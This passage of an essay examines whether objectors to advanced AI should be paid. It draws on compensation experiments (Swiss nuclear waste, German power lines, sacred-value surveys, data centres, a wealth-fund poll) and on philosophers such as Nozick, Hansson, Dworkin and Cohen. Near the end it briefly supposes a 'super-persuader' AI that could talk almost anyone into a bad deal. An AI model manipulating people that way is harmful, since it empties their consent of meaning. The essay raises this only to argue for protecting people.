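The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named a much lower limit on the risk he would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he calls this limit a "Faust parameter" and says it "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. He would accept that risk in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so one person's figure is of little use in estimating what anyone would accept in cash. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a limit like this can't apply separately to every new model, because the risks accumulate. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive.

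### Why the payment has to come first

A company that harms a few people can compensate them afterwards, but if a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or receive damages. A promise to share the wealth later pays out only if things go well, so the people who think AI is most dangerous have the least reason to value it. And once the danger has passed, the company no longer needs anyone's agreement and may be tempted to break its promise.

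The timing of compensation can greatly affect how much risk a person could accept. Suppose she has 40 years left, the danger comes ten years from now, and g is 2. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of each year from 6 to 7. If she got it today, she would be sure of ten rich years and could accept a risk of up to 19%. If she got it just after the danger, she could accept up to 14.3%, and if she got it ten years after that, only 10%.

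Payment is also more likely to come late. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that AI's economic gains will come slowly because production depends on many linked tasks, and those that machines can't yet do will hold back the rest. The dangers could come sooner, since disrupting a single task may cause great damage. In a talk on the paper, Jones adds that AI companies do not bear the risks they impose on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety.

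The Windfall Clause would pay only after a company had made enormous profits, and by then people would probably have lived through much of the danger. A tax on chips could start paying out now, but it would raise far less than $34 trillion. A government could borrow against the future wealth if lenders believed they would live to be repaid.

### When an objector names no price

Some objectors will say that no amount would be enough. The simplest explanation is that they object to the terms of the deal. A mother who believes that AI has a one-in-five chance of killing her may have no price, for the reason shown in the table, but she might name one if somebody convinced her that the risk was 1%. A truck driver might refuse $10,000 a year because he hopes for $20,000.

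Other people object to the question itself. A novelist might be insulted that a company offers money after it has already used her books, or might doubt that it will pay. She might well accept a licence fee she had negotiated herself. Her answer depends more on who is asking, and how, than on what she has lost.

A monk who thinks it gravely wrong to build artificial minds may sincerely believe that no amount of money could compensate him. If so, changing who pays or making AI safer wouldn't help, and experiments on values that people refuse to trade suggest that a larger offer could offend him more. The compensation test has no answer for him because it assumes that some sum would make up for the loss.

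An analyst adding up everyone's losses can't treat all the people who refuse compensation alike. If she counts every refusal as an infinite loss, one person who refuses out of anger is enough to make any change fail. If she leaves the refusals out, she treats these people as having lost nothing, and the total loss will look smallest where the objections are strongest.

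## What happened when people were offered money for something they opposed?

Economists generally expect adding money to an offer to make it more attractive. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that the opposite can happen, because paying people for their blood weakens the sense of civic duty that leads them to give it. As Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow discussed this claim but assumed that a payment would add to people's existing generosity. Researchers have since studied offers of money for living near nuclear waste and power lines, and for giving up land that people hold sacred. Very little of this work concerns AI, so applying it to people who object to AI takes some judgement.

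### Nuclear waste in Switzerland

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for storing radioactive waste, whether they would accept the site. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament paid every resident. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), support among the 305 residents surveyed fell by about half, from 50.8% without payment to 24.6% with it. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference. People usually cite this survey, but a second survey of 206 residents found a smaller drop of about a third, from 41.0% to 27.4%.

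The usual explanation is that payment "crowds out" a sense of duty. A villager may think that the waste has to go somewhere and that she should do her fair share. Once parliament offers to pay her, she starts to think of the site as a deal, and it may look like a bad one. But a generous offer might also have made people suspect that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. Some may have wanted to show the interviewer that they could not be bought. The offer was also hypothetical, so people gave up no money by refusing it.

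Another reason to be careful in applying this result to objectors is that support can only fall among people who had been willing to accept the site. People who object to AI are much more like the unwilling residents, and the totals don't show how many of those residents changed their minds when they heard about the money.

### Power lines in Germany

In *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines*, Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018) asked 6,568 heads of German households to imagine a local referendum on new overhead power lines in their neighbourhood. They randomly divided the respondents into groups and asked each person only once. Some heard nothing about money. Others heard that their own household would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year. A third group heard that their community would receive the same amount per household and would have to spend it on nature and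 the landscape.

Without any payment, 66.8% voted for the power lines. The table shows the share who did so with each offer.

| Who would receive the money | €100 | €250 | €500 | All amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The household | 62.0% | 61.4% | 64.4% | 62.6% |
| The community | 64.7% | 64.6% | 67.7% | 65.5% |

The two smaller household payments reduced support by about 5 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. Payments to the community had no clear effect. When Simora and colleagues left out people in cities, who are unlikely to have a power line built near them, none of the differences was statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that payments failed to raise support than that they lowered it. Any drop in support was also far smaller than in Switzerland.

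Simora and colleagues explain how a payment could backfire with a model based on Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's. A person chooses how strongly to support a project, s, so as to maximise

u(s) = p(s)(b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s).

Here p(s) is the chance that the project goes ahead, b is its benefit to the person, e is the harm it does them and r is the payment. The term m(s, r) is the moral satisfaction they get from supporting it, and c(s) is the effort that support takes. A higher payment makes success worth more to them, but it may also spoil the satisfaction. Support falls if the second effect is larger, which happens when

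pₛ + mₛᵣ < 0.

The first term, pₛ, is how much a little more support raises the project's chances, and it is always positive. The second, mₛᵣ, is how much the payment changes the satisfaction of giving that support. If a person never felt a duty to support the project, there is no satisfaction to reduce, so mₛᵣ is zero and money can only increase their support.

By this reasoning, a truck driver who dislikes AI because it threatens his wages should become more willing to accept it if he is paid. Crowding out is more likely among people who tolerate AI for the sake of a larger goal. Some Americans, for example, accept rapid AI development because they want the country to keep up with China. If the government paid them to accept it, they might start asking whether the payment was large enough.

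Simora and colleagues also asked people who had turned down an offer why, and let them choose more than one reason. Only 10% said the payment was too low, so doubling it would probably have won over few of them. About 37% took the offer as a sign that the power lines would do harm, and 54% cared more about an unspoiled landscape than about money.

Other studies have had better results with payments. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which some people wanted the benefits of nuclear power but not a waste site near them. Economic incentives reduced this problem. The scheme tested also included a local referendum, so residents would have been able to refuse the site. Simora and colleagues also cite a 2016 survey by Cohen and colleagues, in which payments to communities slightly increased acceptance of new energy projects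 in most EU countries but reduced it in Germany. The Swiss result therefore doesn't always hold. A person who uses a chatbot every day but doesn't want a data centre at the end of her road resembles the people in Bonev and colleagues' experiment, and a payment might well persuade her.

### Offers for something sacred

The closest evidence on people with moral objections, such as the monk, comes from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or a smaller allied group. All of them opposed the compromises in the study. Some also said that their side should never make the concession, however much it would benefit their people. These "moral absolutists", as the paper calls them,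 made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

Each person was assigned at random to consider one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal. The first contained only a painful compromise. The second added a benefit, usually money, and the third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side. These are three of the six sets of deals.

| Respondents | Compromise | Money added | Symbolic concession added |
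|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it regards as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Refugees give up their right to return to Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it regards as its sacred right to the West Bank |

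Adding money to the deal made non-absolutists less hostile to it, as an economist would expect, but made absolutists angrier and more inclined to support violence against it. The same thing happened when the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, so cash was not the only thing that offended absolutists.

The symbolic concessions calmed the absolutists, even though they made nobody richer or safer. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among absolutist students, and the odds of strong support for violence fell by three-quarters among absolutist settlers. The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work. Apparently they worked because the other side was also giving up something sacred.

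The deals in these experiments were hypothetical, and the experiments measured what people felt, not what they did. Some of the sums were also small per person. A billion dollars a year was about $140 for each Israeli, so the settlers may have found the offer insulting as well as immoral. The other side in this conflict was also an enemy that had killed members of their community, and most people who object to AI don't see AI companies that way.

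Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012), in *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, list several later studies with the same result, though many come from the same circle of researchers. Some evidence also suggests that practical benefits can be part of a deal. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians and found that both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the existing situation. The most popular deals would improve daily life, for example by letting everyone move freely and visit holy sites. But these results were averages across whole populations, so a popular deal could still outrage the absolutists.

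An objector doesn't have to be religious to think this way. Sheikh and colleagues define a sacred value as anything a person refuses to weigh against material goods, such as a country's right to a nuclear energy programme. They also cite research suggesting that a value can become sacred quite quickly. In one of their studies, 334 Americans chose one statement from each of several opposing pairs, then said whether they would switch sides for any amount of money. Some pairs were about God, and at least one was about preferring a Mac or a PC. On average, people refused to switch on 22 of the 31 pairs they saw.

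Some of the people who said they would refuse any amount of money would probably accept a large enough payment. Even so, in an earlier study that used the same questions, people who said no were also much less willing to sell their position for real money. A poll asking objectors whether any payment would satisfy them would probably exaggerate how many could never accept one, but many of those refusals would be real.

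### Two groups that refused real money

Surveys can only describe imaginary offers. The Sioux and the Amish turned down actual money from the US government, with very different results.

An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux, but prospectors found gold there and Congress took the land in 1877. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus 5% annual interest since 1877, or about $105 million in total. The tribes refused the money because they wanted the land back, and taking it would have meant accepting that they had lost the land for good. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley introduced a bill to return about 1.3 million acres of federal land, but Congress never passed it.

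The money has stayed in government accounts and grown to well over $1 billion. Prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so the offer has at least doubled in real terms. The tribes still refuse it, even though some of their reservations are among the poorest places in the country. Some members disagree, and some have sued to have the money paid out. A novelist whose books an AI company has already used is in a similar position.

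The Amish wanted to be left out of Social Security, the US national pension scheme. Their communities care for their own old and sick members, and they regard insurance as a failure to trust in God and one another. When Congress extended the scheme to self-employed farmers in the 1950s, many Amish refused to pay the tax. In 1961 officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, to cover his unpaid tax. In 1965 Congress allowed self-employed members of qualifying religious groups to stop paying if they gave up all the benefits. To qualify, a group must have existed since 1950 and must support its own dependent members.

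Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, hired other Amish people and refused to pay Social Security taxes for them. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that paying would violate his beliefs but unanimously ruled against him, because the tax system could not function if religious groups could withhold taxes whenever they disapproved of how the government spent the money. It also held that an exemption would impose Lee's faith on his employees. Congress partly reversed the result in 1988. It extended the existing exemption for self-employed members of religious groups opposed to social insurance to cover employees when both they and their employer belong to such a group.

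The Amish exemption worked because refusing the benefit also freed people from the burden they objected to. It cost other taxpayers little, and the community provided the support its members had given up. An objector to AI could give up a dividend, but the government could not in return exempt her from living in a society that uses AI. The Amish exemption would also have excluded a secular philosopher or a monk whose order began in 1990.

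### Wind farms

Payments seem to have a better record near wind farms, at least when local people own part of the project. In *Does Community Ownership Affect Public Attitudes to Wind Energy?* (2010), Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared the Scottish island of Gigha, whose residents own its turbines, with nearby Kintyre, where companies own the wind farms. The islanders were more positive about wind power, but they had bought the whole island a few years earlier, so they may already have been unusually keen on community projects. Even in Kintyre, most people weren't hostile to wind power, so the comparison suggests that ownership makes supporters more enthusiastic but provides little evidence about opponents.

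A 2009 Danish law required developers to offer at least a fifth of the shares in a new wind farm to people living nearby. Neighbours who buy shares become co-owners, so unlike people who receive a cheque, they risk their own money and can earn more if the project succeeds. But, like open investment in AI companies, this offers nothing to people without savings.

Payments near wind farms can also look like bribes. Simora and colleagues cite Aitken (2010) and Walker and colleagues (2014), who argue that people refuse compensation when they see it this way. If a developer offers money while the council is still deciding on the project, residents have good reason to suspect it is meant to influence the decision. A payment that the law requires for every project, whatever the neighbours think of it, is less open to this suspicion. Simora and colleagues also note that several researchers recommend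 involving residents early in the planning, before they feel that others have already decided.

### Data centres

Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like a wind farm or a waste site, and opposition to them has spread widely. Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, notes that politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, have called for a halt to new ones.

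No study appears to have measured opposition to a data centre before and after an offer of money, or to have randomly varied the offer as Simora and colleagues did. The available cases are only suggestive. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a proposed data centre known as Project Blue, although its backers had promised large tax revenues. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and to stop asking for local property tax reductions.

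Microsoft's promise is more an attempt to avoid harm than a payment. It addresses the complaint about electricity costs but does little about noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in mid-2026 that opposition to local data centres had risen sharply. This doesn't show that such promises fail, because opposition might have risen even faster without them.

Who promises the money also matters. Byrne, a British member of parliament, quotes the American think tank Third Way, which concluded that opposition to data centres has less to do with AI than with anger at and distrust of large corporations and government. If so, residents may not believe a company that promises them money. Byrne also cites a British poll from May 2026 in which 65% expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7% expected society to share them fairly. Byrne proposes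 a national fund that would pay people a dividend. That might satisfy people who mainly object to how the gains are divided, but it would not reduce the noise from data centres.

### Writers and artists

Campaigners for writers and artists often ask AI developers for "consent, credit and compensation". In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) trace the phrase to 2017, when it referred to the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. They interviewed 20 people who earn money from art and design, writing or programming. They found that each demand was more complicated than the slogan suggests, and that creative workers wanted protections that companies and governments do not currently provide.

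Creative workers also want credit for their work. Kyi and colleagues cite research showing that such workers will accept less pay to have their names on it. Most countries protect an author's right to this credit, but American copyright law generally does not. A licence fee would not give an illustrator credit if an AI system learned her style from a million pictures and named none of the artists.

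Ajmani and colleagues describe participation in AI as a ladder that runs from information to consent to the power to influence the result, with each rung requiring the ones below it. On this view, a company that pays a novelist after using her books has skipped consent, and no payment can replace it.

Both interview studies are small, and neither shows how many creative workers would accept a payment. Writers received a real offer in September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement concerned past copying and gave writers no say over how companies train AI in future. Some writers opted out and sued separately. Those who accept the money may still object to AI as strongly as before, because they are being paid only to end a legal claim.

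### Support for an AI wealth fund

Most objectors will never receive an individual offer like this. They are more likely to receive money from a national fund like the one in the Sanders bill. The nearly 70% support that Tilo reported in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (2026) comes from a Verasight poll of 1,690 adults conducted on June 18 and 19.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) describes a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". A randomly chosen half of the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had.

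| | "A Senator" | Senator Bernie Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Without Sanders's name on the proposal, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026). With his name, Republican support fell to 48%. Much of the support may be weak, because "somewhat support" was the most common answer in both versions and the published results list no option for people who were unsure. On some of the survey's other questions, a third or more of respondents said they were unsure.

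Verasight breaks the results down by age and party but not by opinion of AI, so support among people sceptical of AI's impact can only be roughly calculated from the published totals. In the whole sample, 60% disagreed that AI was having a positive impact on society, and about 31% opposed the stock transfer when the question didn't name Sanders. Even if all of those opponents were among the 60%, another 29% of adults would be sceptical of AI's impact and still support the transfer. So at least 29 out of every 60 sceptics, or nearly half, must have supported it, and possibly all of them did.

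That doesn't show that a fund would make sceptics accept AI, though it is encouraging for anyone who wants to share AI wealth with them. The question left out the cash payments and voting shares that Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) lists among the bill's terms. Some people may have wanted the money, while others may have wanted public control or liked the idea of taking something away from AI companies. In the same survey, 37% said that AI companies do more harm than good and 27% said the reverse. To find out whether a dividend changes minds, a pollster would have to offer it to one random group and not to another, and ask both groups whether they accept AI.

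### Why some offers work and others backfire

The most important difference seems to be between people who object to something because of what they would lose and people who think it is wrong. In the same surveys, offers of money reduced opposition among Palestinians and settlers who were willing to weigh gains against losses, and increased it among those who were not. A government that makes everybody the same offer may therefore win over the first group and offend the second, and the average response would hide both effects.

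A trusted payer can't solve this problem alone. In the Swiss survey, the money would have come from the national parliament, and support still fell. The settlers reacted badly to money from the United States, Israel's ally. Trust probably matters more to people who would accept the money but doubt they will receive it, which might be true of many neighbours of data centres.

The form of the payment also matters, though less consistently. In Germany, payments to households reduced support, while payments to the community did not clearly do so. In Scotland, shares in a wind farm may have increased support. Symbolic concessions worked where money had backfired, but each required the other side to give up something it held sacred. An AI company that apologized but carried on as before would not be making a comparable sacrifice.

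None of these experiments varied the timing of the offer, so it is harder to say how much timing matters. The Sioux and the novelists received their offers after the other side had taken what it wanted, but they had also lost the power to refuse, and either fact could explain their reactions. The success that Bonev and colleagues report is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since residents in their scheme would get both money and a vote. A vote isn't enough to make a payment welcome, because people in the German experiment also imagined voting in a referendum. But a vote does make the payment part of a proposal that people can still refuse, rather than compensation at best.

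Most people could not refuse transformative AI the way a village can refuse a waste site or a data centre. They would also receive a national dividend whether or not they agreed to anything. Because nobody would be asking for their vote in return, the dividend might look less like a bribe than a developer's cheque does, but cashing it would not show that an objector had consented.

Local cases can also make payment look less effective than it would be for AI. People near a planned power line lose a view, and many of them aren't short of money. A worker who loses her whole income to machines would probably take a payment whatever she thought of its source, because she needs to eat. In a survey, she would count as having accepted the money, although she might have had no real choice.

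## Is an objector owed more than an equal share?

An objector can be owed a payment even if it leaves her as opposed to AI as before, just as a court may award damages to someone who stays angry. It is harder to say how much she is owed. In the example with ten people, equal payments gave everyone 10, but the strongest objector lost 25 from living with the technology, while each supporter gained 5. An economist can calculate the cost of closing that gap, but whether anyone has a duty to close it is a moral question. Most of the philosophers who come closest to answering it were writing about traffic, pollution, religion or a taste for expensive wine.

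### Sharing a risk that everyone runs

Bostrom and colleagues draw a condition they call "universal benefit" from the example of the girl in Azerbaijan. "Everybody who is alive at the transition" should "get some share of the benefit" in return for the risk, and so should anyone else the transition could harm. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider paying people who are endangered by somebody else's activity. The case for paying is especially strong when the victims could not be compensated afterwards, because they would be dead or whoever harmed them would be bankrupt.

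Exposure to the risk gives everyone a claim to a share, whatever they think of AI. An objector and an enthusiast would die in the same catastrophe, and Bostrom and colleagues want each person's share to be "commensurate" with the risk, so equal danger suggests equal shares. Neither has consented to that danger, since using a chatbot isn't agreeing to a risk of extinction. People who build advanced AI or invest in it have arguably accepted the danger, which may be a reason to give them less than everyone else.

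The condition could still favour some objectors, because benefits include more than cash. If AI produces a cure for cancer, an enthusiast gets the cure as well as a cheque. A monk who refuses AI-developed treatments runs the same risk but gets only the cheque, so he would need a bigger cheque to benefit as much. An opponent would answer that the monk is free to take the cure.

Bostrom and colleagues also think a very rich society should satisfy values when doing so would take only a tiny fraction of its resources and people have little other reason to object. An AI-free valley for the monk's order would probably qualify, but a worldwide ban on AI would not, because many people would oppose it no matter how few resources it took.

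### Paying for danger and for fear

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, a defender of strong individual rights, considers three ways to treat an act that might violate someone's rights. Society could ban it, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone it harms, or allow it if that person compensates everyone it puts at risk. He suggests that if nothing can make up for a death, paying everyone put at risk might be the next best thing.

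Nozick also describes a way for people to benefit in advance from payments to the dead. If the law awarded a large sum to the estate of anyone killed, a person could sell the right to that sum to a company and spend the proceeds while she was alive. This could work for factory accidents but not for extinction, since no company would buy a right that it could collect only after everyone was dead.

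Nozick thinks fear matters too. A person may dread a broken arm even if she knows she will be paid more than enough to make up for it, and people who worry but never get hurt usually receive nothing. Objectors who expect a catastrophe already live with this fear, and most enthusiasts don't. That is a reason to pay frightened people more, though it has nothing to do with whether they consented. Nozick wonders in a footnote whether the person creating the risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of paying compensation for fear. An AI company might likewise prefer a reassuring advertising campaign if it were cheaper, which would reduce the fear but not the danger.

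The amount also depends on what counts as compensation. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is barely enough to make a person glad afterwards that the thing happened, from market compensation, which is the price she would have negotiated beforehand. In an invented example, $2,600 a year would be just enough to fully compensate an objector for AI, while an enthusiast would pay $5,000 a year to have it. A developer would gain $10,000 a year from each person's agreement.

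| | Objector | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $2,600 | Nothing |
| Market compensation, if each splits the gain equally with the developer | $6,300 | $2,500 |

If the gains are divided by bargaining, an objector gets more than an equal share because it takes more to win her agreement. But this assumes that she can refuse, and if the developer needed everyone's agreement, the last person to sign could demand almost all of the gain.

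Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. A greater total benefit isn't enough, because a polluting factory could then endanger its neighbours whenever distant customers gained enough. Requiring a benefit for each person at risk is too strict, because a Stockholm resident who gains nothing from most strangers' driving could then stop all the traffic. Hansson therefore looks at whole systems of risk, in which drivers accept danger from one another and people who live near one factory buy what another makes. Hansson would allow a risk to a person only if the system it belongs to is equitable and leaves her better off. The equity condition rules out a society whose upper class leads a protected life while its workers face great danger and are only slightly better off than they would be outside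 society.

Hansson's rule could entitle an objector to more than an equal share. Drivers impose the same kind of risk on each other, but someone who does without AI imposes none of its risks and enjoys few of its products. An equal payment might leave an AI user much better off and still not make the arrangement work to the objector's advantage. The rule would then require either a larger payment to the objector or an end to the project.

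What an objector is owed depends largely on whose estimate of the danger counts. Suppose experts put the risk at 1% and a mother puts it at 20%. Hansson doesn't think it irrational to doubt experts, because for an outsider the chance that they are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. But if the mother's own estimate decides whether the system works to her advantage, no payment may be large enough to compensate her, and she would in effect have a veto.

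### Can payment replace consent?

Hansson doesn't want to give people vetoes. If everybody had one, a woman could forbid her neighbour to drive, he could forbid her to heat her house with coal, and they would end up in "a society of stalemates".

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company who releases a dangerous model should also have permission, but finds it hard to say what form that should take. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Technological progress would stop if each person could refuse a large engineering project, but without that right some people would have to live with a project they never agreed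 to.

Häggström concludes that the medical model doesn't fit, but that companies still need democratic consent before they go ahead. He thinks this would take elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understand that risk, and he saw neither in August 2025.

A vote that settles whether the project may proceed would leave open what the losing side is owed. When an elected government takes a house to build a road, it normally pays the owner, however large the majority in favour of the road. A democracy could therefore approve the AI project and still make extra payments to objectors. An election in one country would also leave out everybody else. American voters can't consent on behalf of the girl in Azerbaijan, so an American election wouldn't change her claim to compensation.

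An alternative to a vote is to pay everyone without first getting their consent. Nozick accepts this in some cases, mainly when getting agreement in advance would be impossible or very expensive, as when nobody can tell who the victim will be. But he specifically excludes cases in which the obstacle is the victim's refusal. A developer could perhaps use his argument for the girl, who has never heard of AI, and for most of the other 8 billion people it can't negotiate with, but not for a monk who has already said no. Nozick also objects that a system of paying afterwards uses people as means to other people's ends, which would still be true if the payments were larger.

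Receiving a benefit doesn't commit a person to the arrangement that produced it. *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* argues that if a benefit can be withheld from someone, she should be able to choose whether to take it along with its burdens. A government can easily withhold a dividend from one person, so by this reasoning, simply sending her one doesn't oblige her to put up with AI. The government can't offer her the same choice about cheaper bread or a richer economy, but she hasn't meaningfully accepted those either.

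Having a say may be part of a fair share. Dworkin (1981) remarks in *What Is Equality?* that someone with no role in deciding whether to protect an environment he cherishes from pollution is poorer than someone with an important role in that decision. An objector who gets an equal dividend but no say in the development of AI would be poorer in this sense than a supporter on an AI company's board. A government could make up for that by giving her a say.

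Consent could also lose some of its value. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. With such a system, a signed agreement would no longer show that the terms were acceptable, and people would need protection from bad bargains they had freely accepted. An objector would need a guaranteed minimum share even if she had apparently agreed to less.

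AI companies have asked neither objectors nor supporters for consent, so if they owe money for failing to ask, they owe it to nearly everyone. Lack of consent is therefore a reason to give objectors a vote, and perhaps a right to be left alone, more than a reason to pay them extra.

### Expensive tastes and religious belief

Some objectors need more than others to be equally satisfied, because of what they like or believe. Dworkin considers a rich man writing his will, whose children include one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes and a sculptor who works in costly materials. If he wants them all to be equally satisfied with their lives, he has to leave extra money to the playboy as well as to the blind child, because someone who likes champagne needs more money to be as content as someone who likes beer. Most people would think this unfair. Dworkin concludes that a just society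 should equalize people's resources, as in his auction, and let them pay for their tastes out of their own shares. He makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treats more like handicaps.

A man who merely dislikes AI, and so pays for a human accountant and driver, runs out of money sooner than his neighbour. For Dworkin, this is an expensive taste, and the man should pay for it himself. The monk's case for a larger share is no stronger. He doesn't think of his faith as an affliction, and he wouldn't want a programmer's life if he had to take her beliefs with it. So he can't easily claim that a conviction he is glad to have makes him worse off than she is.

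The political philosopher Peter Jones reached a similar view of religion in his 1994 article *Bearing the Consequences of Belief*. He argued that treating a belief as something that happens to a person, like an illness, fails to take the believer seriously. If a believer's faith requires him to fast, nobody else owes him for the missed meals. By this reasoning, society owes the monk nothing for the AI-developed medicine he refuses.

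Some burdens come less from the belief itself than from rules other people set. If the tax office accepted only returns that an AI had prepared, the monk's difficulty would come from a rule that officials could easily change. Jones allows for adjustments in such cases, but only if the burden they shift onto other people is insignificant. Defenders of religious exemptions answer that living up to one's deepest commitments is valuable in itself. That argument would help the monk, who would betray such a commitment by giving in, but not the man with the human accountant, who would only be annoyed.

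The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argues that Dworkin drew the line in the wrong place and that the important distinction is between choice and luck. He gives the example of someone who shops at Fortnum & Mason, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market. Making other people pay for this would exploit them. But people don't choose all their tastes, and someone with an expensive taste he didn't choose has had bad luck. As Metapsychology's *Dworkin and His Critics* explains, Cohen calls a taste expensive if it costs more to satisfy than other people's tastes do, so it needn't be snobbish.

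On this view, somebody who dislikes AI but would get used to it within a week is like the Fortnum's customer. Somebody who has tried for years and still can't bear talking to a machine has a claim to help. A monk who grew up in his faith also has one, while a man who converted at forty looks more like someone who made a choice. Cohen admits that many cases are hard to classify, such as grumpy people, who may or may not be to blame for their grumpiness. Some people who dislike AI may be a similar case, because they may dislike most new things.

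Cohen later became more generous to people like the convert. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* reports that he came to favour compensation even for a chosen taste if it rests on a judgement about what is valuable, because we can't reasonably expect people not to form such judgements. The convert would then have a claim to compensation, while someone who had cultivated a dislike of AI for no particular reason would not. The article objects that there is no real moral difference between them. *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015) discusses another objection, from Dworkin. He thought that Cohen's view amounts to the plain equality of welfare that Cohen had set out to improve on, since hardly anyone chooses what to find worthwhile.

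Avoiding AI was free in 2010 and became expensive because other people built it, whereas champagne has always cost more than beer. This helps Cohen's case, because society can compensate a person for the fact that his taste is expensive without judging the taste. Dworkin could answer that other people's choices change prices all the time, and that lovers of horse-drawn carriages had no claim against motorists.

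That seems a fair answer to the man with the human accountant, but many objections to AI have nothing to do with taste. A truck driver may object because of lost wages, and a mother because of a risk to her children. Dworkin and Cohen both treat a loss as "brute luck" if it doesn't result from a gamble the person could have avoided, and both want society to do something about it. Dworkin would pay roughly what people would have insured themselves for if they had all had the same chance to buy insurance, so the driver might recover only part of his wages.

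### Should surfers be fed?

The philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1988 that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public funds. Another philosopher, Philippe Van Parijs, disagreed in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991). Nobody alive today made the land, the minerals or most of the technology with which people earn a living. Van Parijs thinks that everyone has a claim to an equal share of these things, whether or not they want to work with them. If a surfer gives up his share to people who want it, they owe him what it is worth. Van Parijs also counts good jobs as part of the inheritance, because there aren't enough of them and they pay more than it would take to fill them. He would tax all this to pay everyone an unconditional basic income.

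An objector who does without AI is in a similar position to the surfer. If AI depends on centuries of science and on millions of people's writing and pictures, part of it is arguably hers, and she is leaving that part to the users. But this supports an equal share, not a larger one. The surfer gets the same basic income as a banker, whatever his reasons for not working.

Dworkin wouldn't give the surfer extra either. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains that he wants the distribution of wealth to be "ambition-sensitive", so that people who choose less profitable work end up with less. A carpenter who turns down AI could keep his share of what everyone inherits but would have no claim to the higher income he might have earned by using it.

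Critics of Van Parijs say that paying the surfer exploits the people who work. Rawls suggested counting leisure as a good, so that someone who surfs all day already has a share in the form of leisure. The Dutch philosopher Gijs van Donselaar made a more precise objection. Suppose a farmer and a fisherman inherit four fields and own two each. The farmer wants to farm three and the fisherman needs only one, so he rents her his spare field. Without her, he would have one useful field and no rent. Without him, she would have all the land she wanted without paying rent. He gains from her presence while she loses from his, which van Donselaar considers a kind of parasitism.

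An objector who collects money for a share of AI that she would never use closely resembles the fisherman. The comparison works for the farmer in a traditional community who does without AI and has no quarrel with it, but not for people whom AI harms. The fisherman loses nothing when his neighbour plants wheat, whereas the truck driver would be better off if nobody had built driverless trucks. The driver isn't profiting from anyone until a payment has made up his loss.

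Exploitation also requires somebody who works. If machines did nearly all the work, the banker and the surfer would both live off the machines, and few workers would be left to exploit. The objection matters more during a transition, while nurses and programmers still have jobs and pay taxes. An objector who could work but won't take any job that involves AI would then live partly on those workers' labour.

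### Wishing that other people would not use AI

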